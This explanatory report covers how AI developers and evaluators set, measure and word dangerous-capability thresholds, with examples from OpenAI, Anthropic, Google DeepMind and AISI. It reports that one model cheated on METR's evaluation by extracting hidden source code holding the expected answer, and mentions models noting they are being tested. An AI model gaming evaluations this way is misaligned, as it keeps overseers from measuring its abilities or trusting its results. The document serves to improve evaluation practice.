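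ARC Evals recommends that developers state what probability of catastrophe they accept and estimate how likely a model with a given score is to cause one. In its example, a developer accepts a 1% risk over the company's lifetime, which may require keeping the risk from the next few increases in scale below 0.1%. In 2024, it considered a model with a time horizon under one hour unlikely to pose a risk above 0.1%. Leading models now have time horizons well over one hour, so they no longer meet this condition.

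### How reliability changes a time horizon

A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, depends heavily on the success rate required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Both figures come from one curve, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

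Here t is the human working time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as t increases. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58, which gives the other values in this table.

| Required success rate | Time horizon of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 2 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | About 52 hours (extrapolated) |

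Opus 4.5 falls short of an eight-hour threshold at 50% reliability, but the curve implies that it would complete eight-hour tasks about 43% of the time. Three independent attempts at such a task would produce at least one success 81% of the time. If attackers can retry easily, a 20% success rate is probably a more sensible requirement than 80%. A high requirement makes more sense when the concern is a model carrying out a long operation unattended, because nobody would be there to notice a failure and start again.

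A single score can also hide which tasks a model completes. ARC Evals sorts tasks into levels, with tasks at each level about four times as long as those at the level below, and averages the success rates within each level. The sum of these averages is L, and the time horizon in hours is H = 4^L / 60. The table shows two of ARC Evals' imaginary models.

| Human working time | Steady model | Uneven model |
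|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Time horizon (H) | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

The steady model would reach a four-hour threshold, but the uneven one would not. Yet only the uneven model ever completes tasks longer than 16 hours, and the longest tasks include writing a worm that turns a network of computers into a botnet. A developer worried about rare but severe attacks would do better to base its threshold on the success rate for the longest tasks.

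### When the test runs out of hard tasks

AISI uses 80% reliability for its main cyber time horizon. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

By that point the test could barely distinguish between the best models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

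These results are good evidence that both models pass an eight-hour threshold for this kind of task, but they can't show whether the models would pass a forty-hour one. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The tasks test particular skills in isolation, such as finding a weakness in a website, so a threshold about attacks on whole companies needs other evidence.

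### One model with three time horizons

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
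|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If the threshold were thirty hours, the standard method would put Sol below it, though not with 95% confidence, and the other two estimates would put it above. Repeating the same runs wouldn't settle the matter, because the estimates use different definitions of success. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

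METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This evidence is reasonable if progress is gradual, but would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

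An imprecise estimate of a model's time horizon matters less when the threshold is far away. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It could call the model a low-risk improvement because it thought even a time horizon at the top of that range was unlikely to be dangerous.

### "Reached", "not reached" and "cannot rule out"

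A developer that says a model has "reached" a threshold is confident that the model has the ability in question, and one that says "not reached" is confident that the model lacks it. "Cannot rule out" covers the cases in between, where the evidence is too weak or mixed to dismiss the possibility that the model has the ability.

The three phrases describe the developer's confidence, so a model can move from one category to another without becoming more capable. After further tests, the developer might change "cannot rule out" to "reached" if there is a verified success, or to "not reached" if the model fails enough well-designed tests. A run of failures supports "not reached" only if a capable model would probably have succeeded under the same conditions.

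"Cannot rule out" means little without a description of the evidence, because an evaluator who has tested nothing could say the same. The phrase is much more worrying when a model has solved most of the available tests. The developer should also state what result would let it rule the threshold out, so that it doesn't keep using the phrase indefinitely.

ARC Evals proposes a rule for cases where a developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, but the 95% interval for the model's score includes that threshold. The developer should either run the tests again or treat the model as above the threshold. If it reruns the tests, it should correct for having stopped when the results looked good, because otherwise it could keep testing until chance produced a favourable interval.

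### How confident to be before acting

How much confidence a developer needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be its confidence that the model has reached the threshold, M the cost of missing a dangerous capability, and F the cost of a false alarm. Failing to act has an expected cost of q × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. The developer should therefore act when

q > F / (F + M)

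If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

This 5% is confidence in a claim, not the model's success rate. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and a model succeeds in 50 of 1,000 runs. Its success rate is about 5%, but the evaluator can be almost certain that this rate is below the threshold, so the rule gives no reason to act.

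Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 1%, and a model fails all of its first 100 runs. An evaluator who began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely should still be about 36% confident that the true rate is above 1%. That is far above the cut-off of 1/21, so the developer should add safeguards even though nobody has seen the model succeed. The model would have to fail all of its first 302 runs for the evaluator's confidence to fall below the cut-off.

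If failing to notice that a model has reached the threshold would be 20 times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, "cannot rule out" at the usual 95% standard calls for nearly the same action as "reached". But some safeguards are less burdensome than others, and a developer can add those first. If a miss would be 100 times as bad as unnecessary monitoring but only 5 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should start monitoring at 1% confidence that the threshold has been reached and delay the release at 17%.

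The costs are hard to estimate. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, including work that protects computer systems. The cost of a major cyberattack is much less certain, and most of it would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore use too low a ratio and wait too long. This is a good reason for outsiders to help set the ratio.

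The rule also assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If safeguards would prevent only half of it, the benefit of acting falls from about 20 times the loss from a false alarm to about 10 times, and the cut-off rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

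- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel cyberattacks against well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition specifies a success rate, a budget or how many systems count as "many". The company's experts had to judge whether their evidence was enough.

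OpenAI acted before it was certain. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent, including in training and evaluation. These steps fit a rule that calls for action at low confidence, although the company didn't publish a probability or a cost ratio.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the company worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control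 of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

These successes are strong evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected systems. Concluding that it can break into "many" requires a judgement about how far the successes generalise. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range makes that conclusion more plausible, though the range had no human defenders.

In an earlier post, OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach the lower "High" level, which includes giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. This cautious approach avoids overlooking a model that has reached the threshold, but it makes the classification less informative, because readers can't tell which models have shown the ability.

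OpenAI has also changed how it makes decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. Each review considers the model together with its safeguards and the access it will have. The company has also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so crossing a capability threshold is no longer the only thing that can delay a release.

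### Anthropic's two levels for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic separates help with known biological and chemical weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In September 2026, it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had earlier reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 but still applied protections for both levels, according to the news site gentic.news.

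The wording of CB-2 has changed too. An earlier version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer version requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change. Even so, a model that greatly helps a moderately resourced team without matching the best specialists might meet the old threshold but not the new one. If Anthropic published only "not reached", outsiders couldn't tell whether the rewording had affected the result.

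gentic.news argues that thresholds for such extreme abilities bias decisions towards "not crossed", and recommends intermediate warning levels. Part of the problem is that nobody can safely test the complete development of a novel weapon, so direct proof that a model has crossed the line may never be available. A developer that waits for such proof will tend to conclude that the model is below the threshold. Evidence for an intermediate level, such as solving one difficult design problem, is easier to obtain.

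Anthropic has also acted on uncertainty. In 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would give enough help with weapons to require them, according to the model's *System card* (2025). In its 2026 assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed a change in its risk rating to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

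Comparisons with earlier models can replace some direct evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its assessment partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. But a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger at one dangerous task, so the comparison should cover the skill the threshold is about.

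When tests become too easy, developers may rely more on staff opinion to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, criticises Anthropic's assessment of how well Claude Opus 4.6 could do AI research on its own. With an experimental scaffold, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task, well above the threshold of 100. According to the post, Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions to conclude that Opus 4.6 remained below the overall threshold. Employees who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

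### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, published in April, adds *tracked capability levels* for significant risks that may appear earlier. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to test how close a model is to these levels, and tries to give the model suitable scaffolds and computing budgets.

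For each critical level, Google also sets an *alert threshold*, which should give a warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The faster progress is, the lower the alert must be. Suppose the critical level is an eight-hour time horizon and Google tests every six months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow about 2.4-fold between tests, so the alert must be at 3.3 hours or lower. If they double every 8 months, an alert at 4.8 hours would be low enough. Google's framework allows it to test more often or adjust the alerts if progress makes the safety margin too small.

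After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and then prepares a response. The response doesn't automatically include safeguards. If Google considers the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may respond by changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets Google move the threshold after a model has reached it. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

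Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the critical and tracked levels separately. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though parts of it are becoming automated. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Google's summary of its frontier safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds".

At the end of October, Google announced a newer model. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) describes it as the company's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Conclusions about Argon can't be assumed to hold for this model. Google's framework calls for a new assessment when a later version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier model's risk.

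### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the harm also depends on how many people misuse it, how often they try and what they damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate these factors together. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, have mainly applied it to cyberattacks.

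They first choose a scenario, such as criminals attacking a particular kind of company, and divide the attack into steps. The expected yearly damage is then

Damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability that an attempt succeeds depends on the probability of success at each step. Murray and colleagues estimate these quantities first for attackers who use little or no AI, then for attackers who have a model with a given benchmark score.

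A model's benchmark score can differ from the probability that an attacker using it succeeds at a step. A model might solve 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, while attackers who use it succeed at the matching step 30% of the time, because real networks have defenders and the attackers already had some skill. Experts therefore use the benchmark score to estimate how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. They give a most likely value and a range, discuss their reasons and can revise their answers. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field well, Murray and colleagues explore using language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' estimates with those of human experts.

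A computer then draws a value for each quantity from the range of estimates, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. A developer could use the resulting distribution to find the probability that yearly damage will exceed, say, $1 billion.

An example shows how much depends on the experts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each success causes $1 million of damage, and an attack has four steps. The first three succeed with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, so attackers complete all three in 10% of attempts. AI helps only with the last step.

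| Probability that the last step succeeds | Probability that an attempt succeeds | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (without AI) | 2% | $20 million |
| 25% (a sceptical expert) | 2.5% | $25 million |
| 40% (a middle estimate) | 4% | $40 million |
| 60% (a worried expert) | 6% | $60 million |

All three experts have seen the same benchmark score. If a regulator would accept at most $50 million in damage a year, only the worried expert's estimate would justify action. But if AI also let attackers make twice as many attempts, the middle estimate would rise to $80 million. A threshold based only on the model's skill would not account for that increase.

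Errors can also multiply. If experts overestimate the success probability of each of four steps by a factor of 1.5, their estimate for the whole attack will be about five times too high. Averaging several experts' answers won't correct an error they all share, and neither will drawing thousands of values from their estimates.

Comparing the estimates with real attacks could reveal such errors, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. For biological weapons, though, the lack of recent attacks at least limits how high the baseline risk can plausibly be. For now, the results of these models are best treated as organised expert judgement. Dividing the judgement into steps is still useful because critics can see which estimate they disagree with and evaluators can look for evidence on that step.

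### Fixed thresholds or graded estimates

The case for fixed thresholds is that a developer can commit to them before it knows the result. If it has promised to delay release once a model succeeds at 20% of a set of tasks, managers under commercial pressure will find it hard to argue that 25% is acceptable. Outsiders can also check a clear threshold. California law requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them, according to Stelling and colleagues, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

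That benefit depends on wording that outsiders can test. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rely on terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" has the same weakness. When a threshold is this vague, people can continue to argue about how much ability is too much by arguing about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

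Graded risk estimates can reflect the number of attackers, the strength of defences and the effect of safeguards. They also allow comparison with other industries. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, according to Murray and colleagues. No comparable figure exists for AI. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining the level of risk they would tolerate, so even a perfect risk estimate would not settle whether to act.

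The main objection to graded estimates is that a company can always dispute an unwelcome one. If the estimated damage is $60 million and the limit is $50 million, a small change to one expert's answer could bring the estimate below the limit. Defenders of risk estimates can reply that fixed thresholds involve the same judgements, made earlier and often without explanation. Someone who sets a threshold at eight hours has already made assumptions about attackers, defences and harm.

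Regulators could also combine the two approaches. They could use a risk model to choose a measurable trigger with a safety margin, publish their reasoning, and require developers to follow the trigger without redoing the risk estimate each time. Experts could update the risk model on a fixed schedule. The trigger would sometimes be wrong, but a developer couldn't adjust it just because its latest model had crossed it.

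Developers need to choose carefully which quantity a threshold is based on. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is continuous, so developers could follow it as it approached a limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within the limit while longer reasoning made it much better at hacking. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

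Developers will need to revise even a good trigger as tests become too easy. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. ARC Evals warns that a developer that rewrites its tests after crossing a threshold will have the motive and the opportunity to produce the result it wants. It recommends that independent experts, and the public where possible, examine the new tests.

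## Writing the capability statement

Independent experts can examine a developer's tests only if the developer has documented them. Most other readers, including ministers, journalists and security teams, will see at most a paragraph about the result, and often only a sentence. That sentence has to state enough of the test conditions for them to draw the right conclusion.

### How often published claims give the conditions

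Evaluators often leave out the conditions. *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised in September), the audit of academic papers mentioned in the section on elicitation, measured how often. The researchers searched a bibliographic database for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026, which returned 112,303 records. They kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and gave a numerical result. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read every title and abstract, plus the full text of the 4,766 papers with a machine-readable copy.

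For each paper, the audit compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time. It also recorded which settings the paper reported, including whether the model's *reasoning mode* was on. In this mode, a model works through a problem at length before answering. Each row of the table covers only the papers to which its item applies.

| Item | Where the audit looked | Papers that reported it |
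|---|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | Full text | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | Full text | 21.2% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | Abstract | 2.2% |
| Date of the test | Full text | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | Full text | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | Full text | 1.2% |

Every paper in the sample names a model, because the audit excluded those that don't, but the name is often too vague to identify the version. The audit classed the strongest model as GPT-3.5 or older in 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026. Only 33 of these name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others give only the name "ChatGPT". An estimated 52.5% of all abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general instead of the model tested.

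The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 10.45 figure is uncertain because, when a paper gave no test date, the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

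The disclosure rates don't depend on that assumption, but they have limits too. The full texts are a non-random quarter of the sample, and the search probably missed about 40% of the relevant papers in the two topics where the researchers checked. They relied on an AI model to read the papers, although two people coded 231 of them as a check. Nobody repeated the original tests, so the audit can't show how many conclusions are wrong. Papers with negative conclusions did not test significantly more outdated models than papers with positive ones. The sample is academic papers, mostly about ordinary tasks, so companies' reports on harmful tasks may be better or worse.

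### What a statement needs

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for companies that report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Most items in the following table are on their checklist, and the rest come from problems described in earlier sections.

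| Item | What to write |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, who ran it, its reasoning setting and which safeguards were on |
| Task | What the model had to do, in general terms, and how the test differed from a real target |
| Success test | What counted as success, who or what judged it, and who read the transcripts |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, scaffold, extra training and budget per run |
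| Results | Runs and verified successes for each task, with an interval |
| Refusals | How many runs ended in refusal, and how the evaluator scored them |
| Cost | Total spending and cost per success, in tokens as well as money |
| Actor | Whose skill, money and access the test was meant to match |
| Conclusion | What the evaluator infers, with what confidence, and what would change it |

Some of these details look minor but can change how people read a result. The same model can perform quite differently on different companies' servers, for instance because one company has compressed the model's parameters to save money. The test may also differ from the published version. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's report on o3, for which the company changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open questions. Costs in dollars go out of date (a task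 that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year), so Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well.

Readers also need to know who ran the tests. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 lists its own evaluations and the results reported by the developer, Z.ai, as separate sources.

For the conclusion, McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and whether they settled this in advance. They also ask how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. Evaluators can meet the first request by writing a concluding sentence for each possible outcome before the first run, with blanks for the numbers. This makes it harder to turn "succeeded twice" into "can" or "cannot" depending on which answer is more convenient.

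### What official guidance covers

The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST has also drafted templates for public documents about models and datasets and is taking comments until 16 September, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

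A group of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, built on the January draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It tells evaluators to:

- record whether safeguards were on, and justify the choice
- report the uncertainty of the results
- explain how they combined repeated runs into one score
- choose statistics that suit the purpose, such as worst-case figures for a risk assessment
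- develop their prompts on different test items from those behind the final score
- report any cases where the model wrote that it thought it was being tested.

The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, though. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and most of the problems specific to long tasks that a model carries out with tools. An evaluator who followed it would describe test conditions well but would get no help deciding whether one success in ten justifies the word "can".

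A capability statement can specify its conditions and still be a yes-or-no claim. For example, "the model succeeds in at least 1% of runs under these conditions" is either true or false, and another evaluator can test it. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, notes that checking whether a system performs as claimed, "with the stated limitations", is "more amenable to binary findings".

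### An example with two successes

Suppose an evaluator tests a helpful-only model on four simulated company networks, A to D, each with a different weakness. The model attacks each network 50 times at $5 a run. It succeeds twice, both times on network C, and the evaluator verifies both successes.

| | All four networks | Network C | Each other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 of 200 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
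| Success rate | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| 95% interval or upper limit | 0.1% to 3.6% | 0.5% to 14% | Below 5.8% |
| Money spent | $1,000 | $250 | $250 |
| Cost per success | $500 | $125 | No successes |

Two successes on network C are weak evidence that the model can break into only that network, because if all four networks were equally hard, two successes would land on the same one about a quarter of the time. The 4% success rate there may also be too high, because the evaluator singled out network C after seeing the results. If the true rate is 4%, another 74 runs there, costing $370, would have a 95% chance of producing at least one more success.

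Results from four networks are also weak evidence about company networks in general. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the agency's statistical guide, warns that common analyses may "conflate different notions of system performance". Here, the two notions are the model's performance on these four networks and its performance on others like them. Even if the four were a random sample, the share of similar networks on which the model would succeed at least once in 50 runs could be anywhere from under 1% to about 81%.

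A full statement might read as follows, with the remaining details invented:

> We tested version 3.1 of Model X after training it not to refuse, with its content filters off. In each run, it had to take control of the main server on one of four simulated company networks, which had no human defenders. It had a command line, a standard scaffold, no hints and up to 5 million tokens per run. Two reviewers read the transcript of each success and replayed it on a fresh copy of the network. The model succeeded in 2 of 200 runs (1%; 95% interval 0.1% to 3.6%). Both successes were among the 50 runs on network C (4%; 0.5% to 14%). It never refused, and we found no cheating. Each run cost $5, so the average cost per success was $500 overall and $125 on network C. We conclude that this version can occasionally take over network C. We are about 90% confident that a lone criminal with $1,000, the same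 scaffold and a version that doesn't refuse could do so at least once, if failed attempts went unnoticed. Another 200 failures on network C would lower that figure. We did not test the public version, and these results don't show how the model would do on other networks.

The 90% figure is partly a judgement. An evaluator who began by treating every success rate on network C as equally likely would be about 99% confident of at least one success in $1,000 worth of runs there. The statement gives a lower figure because the criminal may be less skilled than the testers, and because very low success rates were more plausible than high ones before any testing.

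The shorter statements "the model can do it" and "the success rate is 1%" are both defensible summaries of the same runs, but each would mislead the people who rely on it.

| Reader | Wrong inference from "the model can do it" | Wrong inference from "the success rate is 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Anyone with an account can now break into company networks | The danger is negligible, or there is only a 1% chance that the model has the skill |
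| Security team | All four weaknesses are equally urgent, and an attack would probably work the first time | An attacker needs about 100 attempts, whichever weakness a network has |
| Another evaluator | Ten runs should be enough to reproduce the result | The four networks are equally hard, and the figure is comparable with the rate for a public model that refuses |

If the security team's network resembles network C, an attacker would need about 25 attempts on average at the observed success rate, for a total of $125. If it resembles one of the other networks, the attack may never work. The other evaluator could easily accuse the first of a mistake, because even if the true success rate on network C were 4%, ten runs there would all fail about two-thirds of the time.

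### Sentences for four kinds of result

The numbers in these example sentences are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. A published version would also name the model and describe the set-up.

| Result | Model sentence | Stronger wording that would be unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable success | "Without human help, the model took over the simulated network in 19 of 20 runs (75% to 99.9%)." | "The model can reliably take over company networks." |
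| Rare success | "The model succeeded in 3 of 300 runs at one task (0.2% to 2.9%), and reviewers confirmed all three." | "Criminals can now use the model to do this." |
| No success | "The model failed all 300 runs, which cost $6,000 in total, so its success rate in this set-up is probably below 1%." | "The model cannot do this." |
| Skill hidden by refusal | "The public version refused all 100 requests, but a version trained not to refuse succeeded in 45 of 50 runs (78% to 97%)." | "The model lacks the skill", or "Anyone can use the public version to do this." |

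The sentence about reliable success describes a single network, so the evaluator would learn more about other networks from trying a second one than from twenty more runs on the first. After a rare success, saying that criminals could do the task with the model assumes that they can pay for about a hundred attempts and that the failures won't give them away. Writing "in practice the model can't do this" assumes that at least one of those is false.

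When no run succeeds, readers need to know how hard the evaluator tried. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 in tokens with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2, and recommends counting money spent on tools and human help as well as tokens. The capability statement is stronger if the evaluator can add that another model passed the same test.

A statement about a hidden skill needs both numbers, because the first alone makes the model look harmless, and the second alone might lead a reader to think the public version helps anyone who asks.

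AISI's April 2026 conclusion about Mythos Preview includes most of these details. The words "at least capable of" present the result as a minimum, and the rest of the sentence limits the claim to a particular kind of target and starting point. It lacks only the success rate, "in 3 of 10 runs". The Kimi K3 assessment used nearly the same words for a weaker result, so quoting that sentence alone hides the difference between the two models.

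In their study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as "a lower bound" on what simple methods can draw out, so readers know that any error is probably an underestimate. They also recommend giving results across a range of budgets, to cover both well-funded attackers and those with little money. By contrast, Anthropic explained a changed risk rating this year by citing "increased uncertainty", which by itself could mean either that the evidence of danger had grown or that the evidence of safety had weakened.

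### What an evaluator can withhold

A detailed report could help attackers. In the example, a criminal would learn that one kind of weakness is worth attacking and roughly what an attack costs. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. They recommend leaving these details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

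The evaluator in the example could withhold the prompts, the scaffold's code, the transcripts of the two successful runs and the nature of the weakness in network C. Companies that use the vulnerable software would need to know about the weakness, but the evaluator could tell the software's maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. If an exact price might attract criminals, the evaluator could write "under $1,000 per success" instead.

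The public statement should still include the number of runs and successes, the state of the safeguards, a general description of the task and the approximate budget. These details reveal little about how to carry out an attack, and without them readers can't tell what the claim means. Withholding the success rate gives little protection once a model is widely available without its refusals, since an attacker could repeat all 200 runs for $1,000. The case for delay is stronger before release, when only the developer and its testers can run the model.

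Outsiders have to take the withheld details on trust, and companies have abused such trust before. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which for five years obscured evidence of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx. The independent body should therefore describe exactly what it checked. "We read both successful transcripts and agree that the attacks were genuine" is much more useful than "we reviewed the evaluation".

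### Keeping a one-line summary accurate

Full statements can also overwhelm readers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to consider non-technical readers, because insurers and regulators increasingly use evaluation results. Evaluators can put a one-line summary first, then the full statement, then the technical details. The summary needs the most care because many readers will read only that.

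*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist, whose three core items are the exact model version, the level of AI capability that the claim is about, and whether reasoning was on. These fit into about two sentences. For a harmful task, the state of the safeguards and the numbers of successes and runs matter at least as much.

An evaluator can leave a detail out of the summary if knowing it wouldn't change any reader's decision. The name of the scaffold can be left out, and so can the interval, as long as the summary gives the number of runs to show how small the test was. The word "simulated" has to stay, as does the fact that the model had been trained not to refuse. The summary for the example would then read: "With its refusals removed, Model X took over one of four simulated company networks in 2 of 50 attempts, at about $125 per success, and failed all 150 attempts on the other three."

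A newspaper will probably shorten even that. The headline "AI model occasionally breaks into one of four test networks" would still be accurate.
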